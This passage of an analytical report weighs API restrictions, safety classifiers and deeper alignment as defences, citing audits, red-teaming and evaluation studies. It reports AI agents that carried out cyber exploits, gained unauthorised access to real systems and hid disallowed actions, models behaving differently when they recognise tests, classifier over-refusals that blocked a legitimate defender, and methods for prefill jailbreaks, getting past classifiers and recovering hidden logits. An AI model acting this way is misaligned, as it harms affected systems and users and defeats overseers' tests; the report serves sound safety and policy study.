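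Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for interfaces that return only text. The auditor collects replies $y$ from a trusted copy of the model and replies $z$ from the interface, then compares how similar they are within each group and between the groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $k$ is the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time at the median, with false alarms in 5% of cases. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven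 deviated from the weights that Meta had released.

A one-off audit is affordable, but hourly monitoring is not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. They send a one-letter prompt, ask for a single token and record the logprobs of the most probable tokens. Identical requests return slightly different values, so they average each token's logprob over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

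$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

To check whether $S$ is too large to be chance, the method shuffles the two sets of requests many times and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as wide. The evaluation covered 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, many with only tiny changes. AUROC here is the probability that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one.

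| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Hourly monitoring, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra | Answers to 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking could pick up a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, the researchers followed 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in 19 services from OpenAI. The number of true changes is uncertain because no provider confirmed one, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also works only on services that return logprobs, which were 23% of those that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

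Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues came close to this sensitivity without logprobs. Under greedy decoding, the toy model opens with a refusal whether that opener leads by 5 logits or by 4, so the text doesn't reveal a small change. They therefore searched for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. At the lowest temperature, rounding and random variation determine which of the two is chosen, so the reply varies between requests. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the same token is then chosen every time. In a larger version of the same benchmark, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for model equality testing at about the same price. The researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter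 Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

The method works only if the user can control the temperature and see the first token the model writes. It failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, and it would fail on the newest Claude models, which reject custom temperatures. Those models return no logprobs either, so their customers can't use logprob tracking or the signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for accountability.

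Model equality testing still works at default settings, and it is good at detecting when a model has been replaced entirely. Gao and colleagues could tell almost any two models apart, although they sometimes missed differences between models in the Llama family. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that what one of them sold as GPT-5 differed measurably from OpenAI's own service. For a closed model, the only reference is an earlier sample from the provider. An outsider can show that the model has changed since then, but not that the original was the model the company had tested for safety.

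### Testing what a model does after a bad start

Safety evaluators, like attackers, use prefill to put a model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself. In one common test, the evaluator writes a history in which the model has already begun to sabotage its task, then checks whether it continues. Without prefill, it could take a very large number of runs before a well-behaved model started sabotaging a task unprompted.

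These tests are less informative if the model can tell that someone else wrote the words attributed to it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026, with several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute) measured this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. The researchers inserted text arguing against the model's usual choice, then asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was placed, and never denied writing text that was its own. When asked in the most effective way, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

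Opus 4.5 also often went back to its usual preference without reporting anything odd, so evaluators can't rely on a model to report that it has noticed. On transcripts of seriously misaligned behaviour, it disowned 88% of the inserted text. This figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison, and a model might disown bad behaviour whoever wrote it. Some clues were accidental, because the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in certain messages. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

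The finding gives more reason to doubt good results than bad ones, because a model that refuses to continue a harmful transcript may have recognised the test, while one that continues has failed whether or not it noticed. On newer Claude models, outsiders can still insert an invented earlier reply, but they can't use the study's other two forms of insertion because both require the model to continue an unfinished reply.

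### The case for graded access

A provider can open these features to some users and not others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Test prompts can cover only a tiny part of what a user might type, and such tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Bucknall and Trager (2023) for a similar point about research, that commercial interfaces offer too little access and flexibility for much outside work. Bucknall and Trager favour structured access, in which approved researchers get extra functions through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

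Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide such access into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model |
|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies, possibly including the full reasoning or a version trained without refusals |
| AL2 | Also read logits and logprobs, change the sampling method and fine-tune on chosen data |
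| AL3 | Also inspect and alter internal states, and fine-tune with a custom objective |

Many paying customers had logprobs and sampling settings in 2024. Both are now in the middle level of a scheme for specialist evaluators. Charnock and colleagues value logprobs because evaluators can use them to estimate how often a model would do something without drawing a huge number of samples. Their list of access methods doesn't mention prefill.

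Greater access helps some audits more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could access. For estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, extra data and computing power mattered more than access. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first layer of hidden states, one level beyond logprobs, was crucial. This suggests that restoring logprobs alone would do little for that kind of audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends ordinary prompting as the necessary minimum because it tests the system as people use it and carries fewer risks.

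Providers worry mainly about leaks. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators with logprobs might work out a model's width, that methods for bypassing safeguards could leak, and that people who assess several companies could carry knowledge between them. An account with extra powers is also worth stealing or reselling, and the fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported show how hard some parties will work to get access. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the call for "non-restrictive" access in a draft of the EU's code of practice, and described the existing norm as access for selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules.

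These worries justify controls but are a weak reason to refuse logprobs to a known evaluator. Recovering a model's final layer takes a great many requests, which a company can count. It is also far harder without logit bias, which most evaluations don't need. Prefill reveals no weights, and its main danger is harmful output, which some evaluators can already get from models with the refusals removed. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. These measures take staff time, which may be the harder obstacle to overcome.

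Existing programmes for researchers mostly offer something other than decoding access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that were open on September 19, 2026, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which grant credits, user seats or computing time. Credits make the ordinary interface cheaper but don't by themselves add functions to it. Computing time lets a researcher run an open-weight model with full decoding access. That helps in developing methods but can't settle a question about a closed model. Six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access lasts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed letting universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers.

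The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, though only for formal evaluations. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final text requires independent external evaluation. A signatory can avoid this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. From August 2, 2026, the European Commission could itself enforce the rules by requesting access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

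The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that includes. Charnock and colleagues think their middle level, which includes logprobs, matches what the code calls "the state of the art", but their reading is not binding. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

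## Whether controlled access can stand in for deeper alignment

These losses would be easier to accept if restricting decoding access spared companies the harder work of deeper alignment, meaning training after which a model stays safe even when someone forces its first tokens or its token choices. There is a serious case that it does. A shallowly aligned model may be ready to continue a harmful answer, but that does no damage until something produces the opening. A company that runs a closed model can refuse to let customers supply one, and it doesn't have to retrain the model to do so. The argument has five premises:

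1. A caller can reach the weakness only through decoding access.
2. The provider controls all decoding access to the model.
3. Callers cannot rebuild the removed features from those that remain.
4. The weights stay secret.
5. The harm to be prevented comes from callers.

If all five are true, restriction is enough. The toy model could still give a harmful answer 90% of the time after its compliant opener, but no caller could raise that opener's probability above 0.0067.

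### Harmful answers through ordinary prompts

A caller needs no special feature to send the same request again. About 0.6% of the toy model's ordinary replies are harmful, so 115 independent attempts would produce at least one harmful reply about half the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0067 \times 0.90)^{115} \approx 0.50$$

Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 on 83% of requests just by repeating them. A provider can watch for repeated requests, but it can't forbid them without annoying ordinary customers.

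Prompt wording is a bigger problem for the argument, because the right words can make a compliant opener probable without any of these interface features. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put a two-stage system of safety classifiers in front of Claude Opus 4 and paid outsiders to attack it. Experts working outside that programme still found universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

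A defender can reply that attacks through the prompt reduce a model's accuracy, and that closing prefill removes an alternative that reduces it less. Some evidence supports this. Two prompt attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 lowered its accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, a jailbreak tax (relative loss of accuracy) of 56% and 34%. A tailored prefill did far less damage to GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy. But the loss from prompt attacks seems to be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost little accuracy under the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried. The premise is false as stated, but the weaker claim that decoding access makes the weakness much easier to reach is probably true.

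### Cloud hosts, fine-tuning customers and staff

Companies also sell their models through other firms' clouds, where the cloud firm publishes the list of settings, but the restrictions can still hold. Microsoft's list for OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, excludes logprobs and logit bias, as OpenAI's own interface did. An unofficial reseller that only forwards requests cannot restore a feature the provider has switched off, but it can hide who sent the requests, which weakens any protection that depends on knowing the customer.

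Fine-tuning is a harder case for the argument that controlled access can stand in for alignment. A customer who can train the model changes its next-token distribution directly and doesn't need logit bias or prefill. The provider can inspect the training data and test the model before serving it, but the attack by Kazdan and colleagues left most opening refusals in place, so a test that checked only how responses begin would miss it. The safest option is to offer no fine-tuning on the most capable models, but that is another restriction, and it would keep customers from adapting those models to their own uses.

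Providers also make deliberate exceptions to their restrictions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections for models that might help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After manual vetting, Anthropic lets some customers with a legitimate need use these models without the real-time classifiers. The company lists abuse of these exemptions as a possible but unlikely way for an attacker to get help, and it pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys on black markets, particularly keys from exempt organisations. Giving auditors logprobs or prefill would create similar exceptions, which would need similar vetting and monitoring.

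Limits on the public interface do not apply to the provider's own engineers. Anyone who operates the servers can read every logit and start a reply with any words, so the company has to rely on internal permissions, logs and trust.

### Partial substitutes for removed features

Callers can recover some of the information that providers remove, but doing so usually costs much more. They can estimate logprobs by counting sampled replies and, if the interface still accepts a logit bias, recover hidden logits by searching over bias values. The higher cost is a good defence against model stealing, because the attacker needs a very large number of measurements and the result is of limited use.

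The same reasoning is less comforting for harmful answers, where one success may be enough. Without prefill, a caller can't guarantee the opening, but might make it more likely by inventing complete earlier replies or writing a more persuasive prompt. If such methods raised the probability of the toy model's compliant opener from 0.0067 to 0.10, 9% of replies would be harmful, and ten independent attempts would produce at least one harmful reply about 61% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying can therefore succeed without prefill, unless something else stops the reply.

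### Theft and later release of the weights

Anyone else who has the weights can run the model without the provider's interface limits or the classifiers on its servers. Anthropic's 2025 report lists theft of weights as another route, which the company considers unlikely. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has since delayed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. The company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

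Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the number of issues was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The repairs are reassuring about Anthropic, but if Amodei is right, companies that have searched less thoroughly may still have thousands of similar faults. A model's weights also have to stay secret for as long as its abilities remain dangerous, which could be longer than the company sells the model.

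A company may also publish weights deliberately. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then released the weights of gpt-oss, while Meta moved from the downloadable Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. These cases involve different models, so they don't show that companies often publish weights they had meant to keep secret. But the article also reports that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. If a company sells access during that delay, its interface limits can restrict access to the model only until the weights come out.

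Deeper alignment would be only limited help if a model's weights were stolen. It stays in the weights, but a thief can fine-tune the model or edit out its refusals. INSEP's training, for example, gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning.

### Agents that misbehave unprompted

The argument's last premise, that callers cause the harm, was reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions. It fits an agent poorly, because an agent runs programs and uses other people's systems, and may do something nobody asked for.

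Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The research page of Anthropic's *Alignment* team describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Removing logprobs or prefill would not have prevented these actions, because they came from the models' own output distributions.

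Shallow alignment may contribute to this kind of failure. Lyu and colleagues found that models tend to continue whatever text came last, and an agent's context fills up with its own earlier steps. If one of those steps is improper, it could affect the model much as a prefill does, although no caller wrote it. No experiment has yet established that this happened in the incidents, so the link is only plausible.

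OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents get around explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about what was expected of them in a test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even where they didn't match the actual rate of misbehaviour.

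A second safeguard is to monitor what an agent writes while it works. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Providers can still examine hidden states, as Lindsey's team does, but this too is work on the model and is separate from restricting what callers may see or set.

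### How safety classifiers add a layer

Defenders of restriction can best answer these objections by presenting it as one layer of protection among several, rather than as sufficient on its own. Anthropic describes its protections for Claude Fable 5 this way, combining classifiers with access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. If two layers would each let through 10% of attacks on their own, only 1% get past both, provided the layers fail independently. If the same weakness lets attacks past both layers, the share that succeeds could be far higher.

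Safety classifiers are a good second layer because they fail for different reasons than interface limits do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's version. Researchers write a constitution, a description of permitted and forbidden content, and use it to generate many training examples. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Because the output classifier checks the text itself, it can catch a harmful answer whether the caller got it through a prefill, a clever prompt or many repetitions.

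Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes two tests of early versions of its safeguards. In the first, 405 invited red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions. The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they took 50 hours on average.

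Those four people's answers were also less complete. Across the eight questions, the successful jailbreak answers averaged 4.8 points for relevant detail, against 7.0 for a model without refusals. Anthropic says this is probably because people moved on once they had a passing answer, so a more persistent attacker might have done better. The more important limitation is that 339 people got at least one answer. Anthropic designed the system assuming that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, and it accepts that the system protects less well if a little help is enough.

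### Classifiers that read the question and answer together

Because the classifiers worked separately, later attacks could use a request and a reply that each looked innocent alone but were plainly harmful together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the request as the model writes. Red-teamers again tried to get the model to answer eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

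| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older system, but two discoveries are very few to base a rate on. If both systems were equally vulnerable per query, a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The two-stage test also used different questions and rewards. The table alone therefore doesn't prove that the exchange classifier is an improvement, though it likely is, given how the older attacks worked.

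Reading everything with a larger classifier increased the cost of the safeguards by about 50%, so the researchers added a cheap first stage. It checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage costs a little computing time and refuses nobody. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the first about a third of that, the first stage's share of the total is:

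$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.10 \times 1} \approx 0.77$$

Most of the money therefore went on screening harmless traffic. To cut that cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe on the hidden states that the model computes anyway, much like the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*. A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm over one odd word, so in training they averaged its scores over the last $M$ tokens:

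$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \left(w \cdot g_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $g_{t-k}$ is the hidden state $k$ tokens before position $t$. Suppose four successive tokens score −2, −2, 5 and −2. The third score alone would give a probability of harm of 0.99, but the average of all four, −0.25, gives 0.44.

The final system uses the probe in its first stage and combines the probe with a separate classifier in its second. It costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the first exchange classifier. Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Anthropic says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of a problem, and an adjustment applies to every request it serves.

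### The cost of wrongful refusals

The 2025 classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say made them hard to deploy. The researchers ran the new system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. For a service with 10 million exchanges a day, refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the number of wrongful refusals is probably a little lower.

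An average over all traffic is a poor measure of how classifiers affect the people they burden most. Someone asking for a recipe will almost never trigger a chemical weapons classifier, while a toxicologist may trigger one every week. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request.

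| Kind of request | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from false alarms |

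Anthropic calls the precautionary zone a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company acknowledges that this blocks more harmless work but doesn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't compare it with the 0.05% for weapons.

Such refusals have hindered a legitimate defender in at least one documented case. @IT reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, but their guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A vetted account might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had obtained one before the attack.

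These classifiers also cover only the subjects their designers chose. A system trained to detect help with chemical weapons may not detect an agent deleting the wrong files. Anthropic's own red-teamers keep finding ways past the classifiers. They add strong protection against sustained misuse of a closed model in a few dangerous fields, but much weaker protection elsewhere.

### Whether deeper alignment makes restriction unnecessary

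The opposite claim, that a company should fix the model and restore the restricted features, is largely right for prefill. If training made harmful continuations improbable after any opening, prefill would expose nothing dangerous, and developers and auditors could use it again.

Deeper alignment does not prevent model stealing. The attack on the final layer depends on the width of the matrix that produces the logits, which safety training does not change. The attacker's requests can all be innocent, so even a model that refuses every harmful request will answer them. Distillation raises the same difficulty because its requests can look like ordinary work.

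Deeper alignment is also hard to achieve. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Recovery training has shown the same fault on a smaller scale, since it worked well against short prefills but failed to stop many 500-token ones. A provider that reopened prefill because its model passed the provider's own tests would risk someone finding an attack those tests had missed.

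*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on several safety tests at once without reducing its general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

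The two findings are compatible. Every fault in the experiment already had public tests, so the agents had a measure to improve. Lindsey is concerned about contexts that the training did not anticipate, which may have no tests. Training on one measure of a known fault can apparently improve other measures of it too. That is useful against prefill, which is a known and measurable attack, but there is less reason to expect training to help against a failure that nobody has described.

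In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. If he is right, it would be premature to lift the less burdensome restrictions now, especially those that protect the weights and barely affect most customers. The case for keeping prefill closed is weaker, and weakens further as training improves, because evaluators need prefill to find out whether the training has worked.

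### How much time restriction buys

Interface limits on a closed model do little to prevent misuse once an equally capable open-weight model is available. To measure how long that takes, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

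On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, on September 1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap on the day the weights came out is more relevant to the value of restriction, because it shows how long someone had to wait for the same abilities without the developer's limits. For Fable 5.1, that wait was 64 days, from September 1 to November 4. The gap then grew to 93 days only because no better open-weight model had appeared. For earlier open-weight releases, the gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

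Other measures put the gap somewhat higher:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | Its own index of general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* | Length of the tasks a model can complete half the time | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
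| The same analysis | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Differences between public and private benchmark results suggest that open-weight models do better on tests their developers can see, so estimates of their lag behind closed models may be too short when based on public tests. The lag in a dangerous skill can also differ from the lag in general ability, and how much restricting access protects depends on the lag in the dangerous skill.

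Some attackers must wait longer because they lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 processors. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below it. People without such equipment can pay a company to host the large model, but they get only the features the host offers, which at several hosts include prefill.

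Open-weight models already pose a practical danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation on Fable 5, but that did not stop anyone who used GLM.

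A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. A software company can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good, and it can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Delay helps less when the danger is knowledge that no software fix can address, such as how to make a toxin. In that case, restriction postpones the risk until attackers have a comparable model, and each new level of ability requires a new delay.

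Sources disagree on whether closing access also slows competitors down. Tom's Hardware reports that hidden reasoning and other defences against distillation, along with tighter chip controls, may help widen the gap to about nine months. Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3. Even if Tom's Hardware is right, that would support hiding reasoning rather than logprobs.

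### Which control addresses which route

Interface limits, safety classifiers and deeper alignment overlap most in defending against attacks that force a reply to begin a certain way. Against most other routes to harm, at least one of the three has no effect.

| Route to harm | Interface limits | Safety classifiers | Deeper alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill or forced tokens on a closed model | Block the direct method | Can stop the reply in the subjects they cover | Makes a return to refusal likely, less so after long prefills |
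| Jailbreak through an ordinary prompt | No effect | Greatly raise the effort needed | Helps in part |
| Harmful fine-tuning by a customer | No effect, unless the provider withdraws fine-tuning | Can still check replies if the provider runs the model | Easily undone |
| Stolen or published weights | No effect | No effect, since the user can leave them out | Remains until someone trains or edits it away |
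| Another developer's open-weight model | No effect | No effect | Helps only if that developer trains for it |
| Recovery of the final layer | Make it much more expensive | Little effect, since the requests are harmless | No effect |
| Reconstruction of a hidden prompt | Make it harder, though replies still leak information | Little effect unless trained for it | Little effect |
| Distillation from replies | Little effect, apart from limits on visible reasoning | Classifiers for suspicious traffic can help find the accounts | No effect |
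| An agent that misbehaves unprompted | No effect | Help only if trained to recognise the action | The most direct remedy, if the training generalises |
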